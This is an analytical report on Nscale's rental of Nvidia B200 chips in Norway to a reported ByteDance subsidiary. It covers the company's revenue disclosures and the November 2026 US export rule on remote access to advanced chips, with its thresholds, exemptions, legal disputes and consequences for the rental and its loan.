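| One customer provided 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue | Prospectus | Documented |
| Spring had a contract for the 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord | Loan agreement | Documented |
| Spring was the 73% customer | Financial Times | Reported |
| Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary | Unnamed people, Singapore records and app-store credits | Reported, with support from public records |
| ByteDance was also the largest customer in the first half of 2026 | Its position in 2025 and its use of other Nscale sites | Inferred |

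### What a company must say about its largest customer

The US accounting standard ASC 280 requires a company to disclose when one customer provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, and to give the amount, but the company need not identify the customer. International accounting standards contain the same exemption.

A company must also count businesses as one customer if it knows they are under common control. If Nscale rented chips to Spring and to a second ByteDance subsidiary, it would have to add their payments together. It almost certainly knew of the connection, because a third party had investigated both Spring and ByteDance for Nscale.

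The SEC has separate rules, in Regulation S-K, for how a company describes its business. Until November 2020 a company had to name any customer that provided at least 10 per cent of its revenue if losing that customer would have seriously harmed it. Nscale would probably have had to name its largest customer under that rule. The SEC then replaced it with a more general rule that does not expressly require a name. A company must now describe its dependence on particular customers where this is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

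Nscale might still have had to say more. A company must include any other material facts that investors need so that its statements don't mislead them, and investors can sue over a prospectus that omits them. The argument for disclosure here is that Nscale could lose ByteDance because the US government forbids the rental, even if both companies want it to continue. Investors reading a general warning about losing customers would more likely think of a customer running out of money or finding a better offer.

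$24 million is very little compared with the more than $103 billion in contracts that Nscale was presenting to investors, most of it from Microsoft and Anthropic. Nscale could have described the risk without naming the customer, for example by stating that a major customer had a Chinese parent and that export controls might end the contract. That would have been more useful to investors than the name "Spring" alone. Nscale seems to have been allowed to leave out the name, but it is harder to justify not telling investors that its main source of income was exposed to US policy on China.

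Nscale's competitor CoreWeave was in a similar position when it went public in 2025. Garfinkle (2025), in *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*, reported that CoreWeave received more than half of its $1.9 billion in revenue from one customer. CoreWeave named that customer, Microsoft, in its prospectus. But Microsoft's name was likely to reassure investors, and Nscale also named Microsoft when describing its future business.

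### The revenue figures for 2025

Seventy-three per cent of $33.0 million is $24.1 million, which matches the $24 million that the press attributes to Spring. The half-year figures are a further check on the customer's identity. Rijo gives Nscale's revenue for the first half of 2025 as $10.4 million, which leaves $22.6 million for the second half.

Even if the largest customer provided all the revenue in the second half, it must also have provided about $1.5 million in the first half. Nscale seems not to have drawn any of the loan for the Glomfjord chips until August, so the customer must have been paying for something else before the cluster was running. This is consistent with the smaller ByteDance project that began operating in early 2025.

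The calculation supports the Financial Times' account without relying on the newspaper's sources, but it does not by itself identify ByteDance, since another early customer could have produced the same figures. It also means that part of the $24 million was not rent for the 2,304 B200s.

### The largest customer in 2026

CNA reports that Nscale's largest customer provided 52 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Nscale did not name this customer either. Fifty-two per cent of Nscale's $140.6 million revenue for the half-year is about $73 million, three times what the largest customer paid in the whole of 2025.

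It is tempting to assume that this was ByteDance again. If the customer rented only the Glomfjord cluster, however, it paid a remarkably high price. The first half of 2026 had 181 days, or 4,344 hours, so the rent per chip-hour would be

$73.1 million ÷ (2,304 chips × 4,344 hours) ≈ $7.30.

At that rate, less than a year's rent would have covered the $140 million that Nscale raised for the cluster. Covering a three-year loan on the terms assumed earlier required only about $2 per chip-hour.

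Two other deals for similar chips give an idea of the price of large contracts: Nscale's $2 billion proposal to ByteDance for 27,000 GB200s, and Tencent's $1.2 billion contract for 15,000 B200s. The table shows the rent per chip-hour for several possible contract lengths.

| Deal | Total per chip | Over 2 years | Over 3 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale's proposal to ByteDance | $74,000 | $4.23 | $2.82 | $1.69 |
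| Tencent's contract | $80,000 | $4.57 | $3.04 | $1.83 |

Either deal would reach $7.30 only if it lasted 14 or 15 months. Neoclouds charge much more for renting a few chips by the hour, so $7.30 is possible, but a customer that reserves thousands of chips normally gets a large discount. In September 2026, CNA reported that Nscale's competitor Nebius had raised its prices and that CoreWeave was signing contracts at higher prices. These increases would not normally affect a rent that Spring had agreed in May 2025.

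Nscale's revenue in late 2025 is better evidence, because it includes the rent from the cluster. CNA's *Nscale expects 14-fold revenue surge in amended IPO filing* gives revenue of $21.3 million for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $11.7 million for the last three. If all 2,304 chips ran throughout those three months and no other customer paid anything, the rent was $2.30 per chip-hour. Other customers probably paid something, which would make the rent lower. A rent of $7.30 would be possible only if, on average, fewer than a third of the chips were earning rent in that period.

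The customer that paid $73 million therefore almost certainly either rented more than the Glomfjord cluster or was not ByteDance. Nscale had other capacity to offer. The trade site ServerNews reports that the prospectus lists five operating data centres with a combined 55 megawatts, while ByteDance's cluster at Glomfjord needs about 4 megawatts.

### Whether Iceland explains the difference

The Hindustan Times, in its account of the December article, reported that ByteDance also uses Nscale's capacity in Iceland. In November 2025 Nscale agreed to rent 15 megawatts at a site there from Verne, which runs data centres in the Nordic countries. Jenkins (2025) writes in *Verne and Nscale announce 15MW AI infrastructure deployment* that Nscale would install about 4,600 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips during 2026. These are a more powerful version of the Blackwell chips at Glomfjord.

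The first phase, of 7.5 megawatts, was complete by April. Tech and Business' *Nscale and Verne complete first phase of AI GPU deployment in Iceland* says the delivery included 64 liquid-cooled racks of GB300s. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so 64 racks would hold 4,608, roughly the number planned for the whole project. But judging by the power figure, only half the project seems to have been finished, and Nscale may not have switched on every rack at once.

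Suppose ByteDance rented the Glomfjord chips at $3 an hour for the whole half-year, and chips in Iceland at $4 an hour from April to June. Both prices are assumptions.

| Capacity rented | Revenue in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Glomfjord only | $30 million |
| Glomfjord and 2,300 chips in Iceland | $50 million |
| Glomfjord and 4,600 chips in Iceland | $70 million |
| Revenue from the largest customer | $73 million |

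The two sites could therefore account for nearly all of the $73 million, but only if ByteDance rented almost every chip in Iceland and all of them were working by April. If only half were working, ByteDance would have had to rent more elsewhere or pay higher prices.

The timing fits this explanation. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reports that Nscale's quarterly revenue rose from about $37 million to more than $100 million. These add up to roughly the half-year total, so the increase came between the first and second quarters, when the first phase in Iceland was ready. But other customers' projects could also have started then, and neither Jenkins nor Tech and Business names the company that used the Icelandic chips.

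If another company was the largest customer, ByteDance's share could have been at most 48 per cent, or $67 million. If ByteDance rented only the Glomfjord cluster, at $3 an hour, its share would have been about 21 per cent. Its share in the first half of 2026 could therefore have been anywhere between these two figures, even if its rental at Glomfjord continued unchanged.

### The forecast of less than 20 per cent

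Tom's Hardware reported that Nscale expected the Spring contract to fall below 20 per cent of its revenue as other business grew. The prospectus never mentions Spring, so Nscale cannot have made this forecast about Spring by name there. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, says the forecast was about Nscale's largest customer, which accounted for 52 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. It applies to Spring only if Spring, or ByteDance as a whole, was that customer.

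Faisal adds that Nscale expected the fall "this year", which would require very rapid growth if the customer kept paying $73 million every six months. The customer would then pay $146 million in 2026, and Nscale's total revenue would have to exceed $731 million for that to be less than a fifth. CNA's November article puts revenue for the first nine months at $307.5 million, so Nscale would need more than $423 million in the last three months, about two and a half times its revenue in the previous three. The forecast is easier to believe if Nscale expected the customer to pay less in the second half, or if it meant the customer's share at the end of the year rather than over the whole year.

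ByteDance's share of Nscale's revenue could fall without ByteDance renting less. Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than four times its revenue for all of 2025, so a customer could have doubled its spending and still gone from 73 per cent of revenue to about 34 per cent.

### What the companies said

Nscale has not publicly confirmed or denied that Spring belongs to ByteDance. When reporters asked about its business with ByteDance in November 2026, it declined to comment because it was in the "quiet period" before its listing, according to Faisal. US securities law restricts what a company may say outside its prospectus during this period, but Nscale could still have added the information to the prospectus itself. It amended the prospectus in November, but The Observer, a British newspaper that Faisal cites, found that the new version did not mention the relationship with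 ByteDance either.

ByteDance did not immediately respond to the questions in November. Its April 2025 statement therefore remains the clearest acknowledgement from either company that they do business together. The statement did not mention Spring or the Glomfjord cluster, and Spring did not sign its contract for the cluster until the following month.

The press accounts of the September report contain no comment from Nvidia about Glomfjord, although the company had defended similar rentals in Malaysia. Nvidia had a direct interest in Nscale's listing. CNA reported that it had just agreed to buy $1 billion of Nscale's convertible bonds, which can be exchanged for shares. Rijo notes that Nvidia will also be the only holder of Nscale's non-voting shares.

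### Reactions in Norway and Britain

The Financial Times report caused little public debate in Norway or Britain. Seglsten's article appeared the next day in Digi.no, a Norwegian technology news site. It described the rental as a legal loophole, took its main facts from the Financial Times, and quoted no Norwegian officials, politicians or local residents. In Britain, the Financial Times covered the rental first and The Observer followed later. Neither government seems to have commented publicly on ByteDance's use of the chips. Journalists identified no law that the deal had broken, and the restrictions it avoided were American.

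On 9 November, the Norwegian government announced limits on data centres because it feared a shortage of electricity and higher prices, according to the Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026). The national grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving connections for new data centres until a licensing scheme was ready. The scheme will favour sites that serve defence, health care and other critical services, and the government plans to restrict global cloud companies' access to land and power. The article does not mention Nscale or ByteDance.

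## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Eight weeks after the Financial Times named ByteDance as Nscale's customer, BIS began to require a licence when a data centre outside the United States provides companies from restricted countries with more than a set amount of computing power. The Glomfjord cluster has nearly seven times that amount. The US government had been moving towards such a rule since well before the report.

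### A bill in Congress and a rule without it

Congress tried to regulate remote access before BIS did. Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over foreigners' use of controlled goods through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it on 12 January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats backing the Senate version, but the bill had not become law when BIS acted in November. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, in this case in early January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to start again.

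In the week of the House vote, BIS also loosened its policy on selling some weaker chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would judge licence applications for these chips case by case and wanted checks on customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A Chinese group could not get round the limits on the strongest chips by buying them through a subsidiary abroad. The 2023 ownership test already required a licence for such purchases, and BIS repeated this in November 2026. Renting was the remaining legal way to use large numbers of B200s.

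Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after reports of a relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion of chips to China, and the company says its business is lawful. US intelligence officials allegedly suspected the former head of being a Chinese operative, a claim NPR had not verified in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Tom's Hardware wrote in *New US rules aim to close loophole* that Huang might soon return to the job.

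BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes its own rules. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### Twelve million TPP

BIS released the text of the rule on 16 November, though its announcement is dated 15 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it at once while BIS collects comments and considers changes. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

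BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier knows they are destined for a data centre where a restricted-country company will have access to "a significant volume of computing power". This applies whether the company rents the chips directly or through somebody else. BIS wants to prevent both training and running advanced models, whereas its guidance of May 2025 had listed only training.

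The threshold is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this threshold into an equivalent amount of hardware.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 54,000 | 223 |

The Glomfjord cluster's total is 2,304 × 36,000 = 82,944,000, or 6.9 times the threshold. To get below it, Spring could keep at most 333 chips. In practice, it could keep only 41 of its 288 servers, because a 42nd would put it over the limit.

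Under the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, ByteDance would need more than two and a half years to train a model like Doubao-pro on 333 chips. It could still use them to answer a few short questions a day from each of about eight million people. The limit therefore rules out serious training runs but allows a modest commercial service or experiments with small models.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let many customers receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The gap is even larger with BIS's guidance of May 2025, in which BIS asked suppliers to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more. In standard servers, 333 B200s draw about 0.6 megawatts.

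TPP measures how fast the chips can calculate, regardless of how long a customer rents them. A company that rents 333 B200s for a year gets as much computing as one that rents all 2,304 for 53 days, but only the short rental would be over the limit. The limit is easy for BIS to check because operators already record how many chips each customer rents. However, a customer can do a fair amount of work while staying below it by renting fewer chips for longer.

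### The older test of who uses most of a data centre

The new threshold applies in addition to BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 ownership test, which concerns tenants that use more than half of a data centre's computing power. That test has no 12-million minimum, so one requirement can apply to a tenant when the other does not.

| B200s rented by a Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the data centre? |
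|---|---|---|
| 300 of 8,000 | No | No |
| 300 of 400 | No | Yes |
| 2,304 of 8,000 | Yes | No |
| 2,304 of 3,000 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia told data-centre operators early in November that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. That instruction resembles the older test. An operator that rented 2,304 of a building's 8,000 chips to a Chinese company, for example, could follow the instruction and still need a licence under the new test.

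A data centre that is only over the new threshold gets time to apply. But if its tenant used more than half of the computing power, BIS may say that shipping the chips broke the rules, and it encourages companies in that position to report themselves. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises them to speak to a lawyer first. An application to continue serving a large Chinese tenant could give BIS much of the evidence for an older violation.

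### Linked sites and customers' customers

BIS adds together the computing power in "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data between them. If a Chinese company rents 200 B200s in Norway and 200 in Iceland, each group has a TPP of 7.2 million, for a total of 14.4 million. The customer is over the threshold if the two sites operate as one system, but apparently not if they only have the same owner.

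The text is less clear on whether an operator must count two unrelated Chinese customers with 200 chips each together, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no definite answer. If it must, the 12 million cap applies to a data centre's entire business with restricted-country companies. Otherwise, the cap applies to each customer separately, and the operator of a large site could keep adding small Chinese tenants, at least until they took up more than half of it.

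The rule also applies when a company in another country acts as an intermediary between the data centre and the restricted-country company. Spring's registration in Singapore makes no difference if ByteDance is its ultimate parent. Supplying an independent customer can also trigger the requirement if the supplier knows that the customer will train models for a restricted-country company, take part in such training, or provide models to such a company.

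The last possibility is broad. For example, a German software company might rent 500 B200s to run its own model and sell access to businesses across the world, including a Chinese carmaker. The carmaker rents no chips, but some of the computing is done for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. This is hard for a service in which thousands of users share the same chips.

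The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have never been exported, and that an in-country transfer means a change within a foreign country. ByteDance would therefore need a licence under this rule to rent 2,304 B200s in Norway, but not in Texas. The limits of export law explain this gap in a measure against remote access. The gap also makes some sense for security, because US agencies can collect more information from American providers.

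### Chips that stay where they are

Export rules traditionally apply when goods move, but most of the chips that Chinese companies rent are already installed. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer (in-country), even if the chips stay where they are. If a Norwegian data centre replaces a European tenant with a Chinese one on the same 2,304 chips, its owner needs a licence before the new tenant starts.

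That duty falls on whoever possesses the chips at the time, including a company that took no part in importing them. So that later owners know about it, suppliers who ship chips without a licence must now warn the recipient in writing and keep a record of the notice. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists what the notice must include, such as the threshold and the duty to check customers.

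Spring's chips had already been running for a year or more when the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS added a separate provision to cover existing services. A data centre that already provided a significant volume of computing power to restricted-country companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

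It is less clear what law an operator would break by continuing without a licence. BIS says that such a data centre will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to restrict later shipments than a ban on the rental itself. WilmerHale notes that the text does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. The text also does not define "significant" for existing services, although BIS seems to have the 12 million in mind.

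The threat may be enough to deter a neocloud that depends on new Nvidia chips. BIS also gave itself the power to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular goods, without first changing the rule for everyone.

The main requirement depends on whether the data centre serves restricted-country companies above the threshold, apparently regardless of which chips they use. While Spring kept its 2,304 B200s, a supplier that knew about them would apparently need a licence to send further advanced chips to the same data centre, even chips for a Norwegian hospital. The same would apply to any linked sites. One Chinese tenant could therefore delay deliveries to customers with no connection to China, which gives an operator a strong reason to separate its sites or stop serving the tenant.

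### What suppliers now have to ask

In May 2025, BIS only recommended that suppliers ask about users, but the November rule makes those questions very hard to avoid. A company that sells chips or servers to a foreign data centre must now obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control from restricted countries. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

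Under the earlier rules, a supplier that had heard nothing about a Chinese tenant could say that it lacked knowledge, provided it had not deliberately avoided finding out, whereas under the new rule an unanswered question counts against the supplier. In the Norwegian case, the answer was available early, because a third party had investigated Spring and ByteDance for Nscale by the time of the loan or soon after.

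Assembling the servers abroad doesn't avoid the controls either. The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts. BIS has removed this exemption for products that contain the chips and are destined for a prohibited data-centre use, so it treats a server built in Taiwan for such a use like the Nvidia chips inside it.

Katten recommends that lenders check for export-control risks before financing a data centre, and that loan agreements treat a breach as a default. Macquarie had attached similar conditions to the Glomfjord loan 17 months earlier. It also required Nscale to watch for suspicious use of the chips, which goes beyond BIS's new checks, since those mostly concern who the customer is.

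### Five countries, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS added a separate licence requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The requirement applies whatever the buyer wants the chips for. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom.

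Norway is not on the list. Spring is a Singapore company, but the chips it rented never went to Singapore, so this part of the rule does not affect the Glomfjord contract. It matters far more for ByteDance's larger plans, such as its cluster in Malaysia. The 36,000 Blackwell chips for that cluster would have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion if they were B200s, 108 times the remote-access threshold. A Singapore cloud company that still had chips to bring in would need a licence because of both the country and the customer. An American company such as Oracle could use the exemption for its shipments to Malaysia, but it would still need a licence to serve ByteDance there, because WilmerHale finds no exception for American operators in the remote-access control.

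BIS may add more countries. It also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export-control system.

In the same rule, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had declined to enforce for 18 months. The repeal ended the country tiers and their quotas. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), BIS also removed the control on the parameters of advanced models. It kept the provision that brings certain foreign-made chips under US rules wherever they are.

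With the model control removed, BIS no longer has a rule that would require a licence to send an ordinary commercial model from Norway to China, but it now restricts who may use a large cluster. The Diffusion Rule would have regulated the largest models after training, while the new rule is meant to prevent their training on rented American chips.

### The recommender exemption and the owner of TikTok

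BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that pick products for an online shop's front page or the next video in a feed. It argues that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption seems to fit TikTok closely, since the app's main function is to choose videos based on a user's past behaviour.

The exemption applies only if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Legal 500 adds that it excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or that incorporates a model that does.

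| ByteDance's possible use of rented chips | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| Ranking TikTok videos, with no generative model involved | Probably |
| Ranking videos with help from a language model that can write text | Probably not |
| Running Trae, which writes software | No |
| Running Dola, which answers users in text | No |
| Training a new version of Doubao | No |

The second row may matter most in practice. A video app can use a language model to summarise a clip and then rank the clip by that summary. Users see only the ranking, but the system contains a model that generates text. Under a strict reading, the whole system would not qualify for the exemption, and companies that have merged such models into their feeds could not easily separate them.

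Nobody has reported that Spring ran TikTok's recommendations at Glomfjord. App stores credit two products to Spring, Trae and Dola, which both generate new content. If the chips served those products, the exemption would not help Nscale keep its tenant.

It is also unclear whether Spring would need a licence for a cluster with mixed uses. Suppose it used 2,000 chips for TikTok's feed and 304 for Trae. The 304 chips have a combined TPP of 10.9 million, just under the threshold, so Spring would need no licence if exempt computing does not count towards it. But the exemption covers computing power provided only for recommender systems, and BIS might say that a tenant who also writes software on the cluster loses the exemption entirely.

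Even when the exemption clearly applies, whoever relies on it must report to BIS the restricted-country company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks made. An exempt rental would therefore no longer be secret from the US government, as the one at Glomfjord may have been.

Operators would also struggle to prove that the customer had used the chips only for recommendation models, because they can infer little about a model's purpose from power and traffic readings. Nscale could ask ByteDance for a written promise, but to verify it Nscale would need to see code that ByteDance has strong commercial reasons to protect.

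Katten points out that the rule contradicts itself on recommender systems. The regulation exempts them, but according to the rule's introduction, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. BIS may have meant to give those operators time to file their reports. Until BIS explains the passage, operators have good reason to ask it before relying on the exemption.

The exemption for recommendation systems is also in some tension with the rule's security argument. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule, and a recommendation system helps decide which information millions of people see. BIS presumably had generated falsehoods in mind, and a feed can be misused without a large rented cluster in Norway. But the exemption is easier to defend as a way of sparing ordinary commerce than as a finding that recommendations are harmless.

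### Whether BIS may regulate a rental in Norway

Nscale is British, its data centre is in Norway, and its tenant is registered in Singapore. The rental took place outside the United States. BIS bases its claim to jurisdiction on the chips rather than on what a British company does in Norway, because the EAR continue to apply to controlled American goods after they leave the country.

WilmerHale doubts that the distinction holds throughout the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the firm thinks BIS now appears to be regulating a service that non-US companies provide. In 2009, BIS said that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. It also campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

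The government answers that the control is "a logical extension of existing controls". A company from a restricted country already needs a licence to obtain the chips, so BIS sees no reason to let the same company use large numbers of them remotely. It adds that such computing power could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and other military and intelligence work. This is a reasonable argument for having the rule, but a weaker argument that the 2018 act permits it, because the act may not cover remote access even if leaving it uncontrolled is harmful.

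BIS's position is strongest for chips that have not yet left the supplier. A government that can refuse an export can generally also attach conditions to it, and the 2009 letter accepted that a licence exception could restrict remote use of exported computers. A British company that buys B200s from Nvidia today learns the conditions before it pays.

A change of tenant is a closer question. The EAR already defined an in-country transfer to include a change of end use, so BIS has some text to rely on. Opponents can reply that the data centre is still using the chips as before, to rent them out, and that BIS long treated the customer's side of that arrangement as a service. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without entirely abandoning it. A provider that rents out 300 B200s in a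 large data centre still supplies a service that needs no licence, but BIS says that a provider renting out 334 is transferring chips. BIS can argue that any control on large-scale use needs a cut-off, but that does not explain why the legal character of the deal should change there.

The claim is weakest for a case like Glomfjord. The exporter shipped the chips in 2025, apparently without a licence condition on remote use, and the tenant has not changed since. BIS cannot point to any new movement, owner or use of the chips. It can only argue that the arrangement was already unlawful, which depends on its disputed reading of the 2023 test, or threaten to withhold future chips.

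Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that a prohibition had existed for three years without anyone being told. Companies had some reason to be surprised, because Nvidia said openly in 2026 that the rules allowed such clouds "by design", and BIS had not publicly corrected this before November.

Lawyers for the industry also object on practical grounds that many existing contracts give an operator no right to know who its customer's customers are, so it may have to renegotiate them within weeks. The rule does not exempt contracts that companies signed while renting was legal. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period to challenge the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. BIS's main concessions to existing business are the 90 days, a 30-day allowance for shipments already in transit,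 and the possibility of a licence.

China objects on broader grounds. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take measures to protect its interests. The complaint has some merit, since Norway and Britain did not adopt the rule that their companies must now follow. But the United States has applied its export controls to foreign companies for decades, and the rental depended on an American product.

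Courts may never decide whether BIS had the power to issue the rule. The 2018 act shields BIS's decisions from most ordinary forms of judicial review, so a company would have to show that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The company would also be suing the agency that decides whether it can get more chips. Congress could end much of the uncertainty by passing the Remote Access Security Act, although that would not establish that BIS already had the power in November 2026.

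### How BIS will judge applications

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, which is more favourable than its policy for sales. It would presume denial if ByteDance asked to buy 2,304 B200s for a building in Norway, but not if Nscale asked to rent ByteDance the same number there. Renting therefore keeps part of its advantage over buying, though it has lost the main one, which was that it didn't require permission from BIS.

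BIS has given more detail about the five countries than about the rest of the world. For shipments to those five, it will consider the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS. Norway would probably do well on the last two, but these criteria do not formally apply to a rental in Norway, where the customer and its use of the chips are likely to matter more. An applicant might offer to limit the work to certain products or to allow inspections of it, and BIS can make such promises conditions of a licence.

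Politics will probably also affect whether ByteDance gets a licence. Global News reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement and expected to meet Xi Jinping there. The US could grant ByteDance a licence as a concession in trade talks, or refuse one to apply pressure.

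Applicants may also run out of time. Data centres with large Chinese tenants all have the same deadline of 17 February, so BIS may receive many applications at once, each with ownership records and technical details to examine. Operators must have a licence by then, not just a pending application, so a slow decision could have the same effect as a refusal.

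## Nscale after the rule: licences, suppliers and other Chinese customers, to December 2026

On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Bloomberg reported that Nscale would have to apply for a US licence to keep giving ByteDance access to Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland, according to Faisal. The Glomfjord cluster in Norway has nearly seven times the computing power that BIS allows without a licence. In Iceland, ByteDance would pass the limit with 223 of the roughly 4,600 Blackwell Ultra chips that Nscale planned to install. Nscale rents space there from Verne but installs the chips itself, so Nscale is presumably responsible for the licence at both sites.

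Nscale needs the licence by 17 February 2027. The press reports up to early December don't mention a decision, or whether Nscale has applied.

### What could happen to the Glomfjord rental

BIS may license the rental. If it doesn't, Nscale can shrink the rental, find another tenant or end the service. The effect on revenue depends on the rent, which neither company has published. Nscale's revenue in late 2025 implies a rent of no more than about $2.30 per chip-hour if the whole cluster was running. A new tenant might pay more. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* cites $3.09 for a three-year B200 contract, from a 2025 filing by the Japanese operator Datasection. The table uses $2.30 for Spring and $3.09 for anyone else, and assumes that rented chips earn money every hour of the year.

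| Outcome | Yearly revenue from the cluster |
|---|---|
| BIS licenses the whole rental | $46 million |
| Spring keeps 328 chips and the rest stand idle | $7 million |
| Spring keeps 328 chips and other customers rent the rest | $60 million |
| A new tenant rents all 2,304 chips | $62 million |
| The service ends and nobody replaces Spring | Nothing |

Payments on the Macquarie loan would be about $41 million a year if it runs for three years at 10 per cent, as assumed earlier.

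A licence would change the least. Spring would keep paying rent, which is Macquarie's main source of repayment. But BIS could later revoke the licence, so a lender would probably trust this income less than it did in 2025. If the decision came late, Nscale would lose about $3.8 million in rent for each month without service, slightly more than one loan instalment.

Cutting Spring's rental to 328 chips, or 41 full servers, would avoid the need for a licence only if BIS did not count the Icelandic chips as part of a linked site. Spring's remaining rent would cover about two months of loan instalments a year, so for the lender this would be almost the same as losing Spring. Repayment would depend mostly on who rents the other 1,976 chips.

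The market in 2026 favoured Nscale because demand had pushed up rental prices. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Tom's Hardware put one-year contracts for the H100, an older model, at about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.80 in August 2026, a rise of almost two thirds. At $3.09 an hour, Nscale could pay the instalments with only 65 per cent of the Glomfjord chips rented. However, the August prices predate the rule, and other operators may now also be trying to replace Chinese tenants.

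Nscale has replaced a large customer before. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at a Narvik site originally planned for OpenAI. That is encouraging for Nscale, but Microsoft was ordering new hardware, whereas a tenant at Glomfjord would get 2025 chips. Microsoft has also turned down an option to rent more computing power from Nscale in Texas, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale considers delaying $35 billion IPO*.

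If the service ended and Nscale found no new tenant, the loss of revenue from Glomfjord alone would be small for a company of its present size. The revenue figures CNA reported imply that Nscale took in about $167 million between July and September 2026. At $2.30 per chip per hour, the Glomfjord cluster would have provided $12 million of that, or 7 per cent. If ByteDance also rented all 4,600 chips in Iceland, at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, the two sites together would have brought in $52 million, or 31 per cent.

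The loan would remain outstanding. If Nscale drew all $105 million in August 2025 and has paid equal instalments since, it will owe about $56 million at the February deadline on a three-year loan, or $79 million on a five-year one. The Business Times reports that Nscale raised $3.36 billion in September, so the group could afford to repay Macquarie. Whether the group must do so depends on whether the parent company guaranteed the loan.

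Other banks have already reacted to the rule. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* describes a loan that Aolani Cloud was arranging to buy chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia. Bankers at five lenders said they had discussed withdrawing or not joining because the deal might violate the rule, and some considered the loan dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to complete the project lawfully. Those banks could wait because they had not yet lent the money, but Macquarie has already financed chips that are in use, so it needs a lawful source of rent, whether Spring or someone else.

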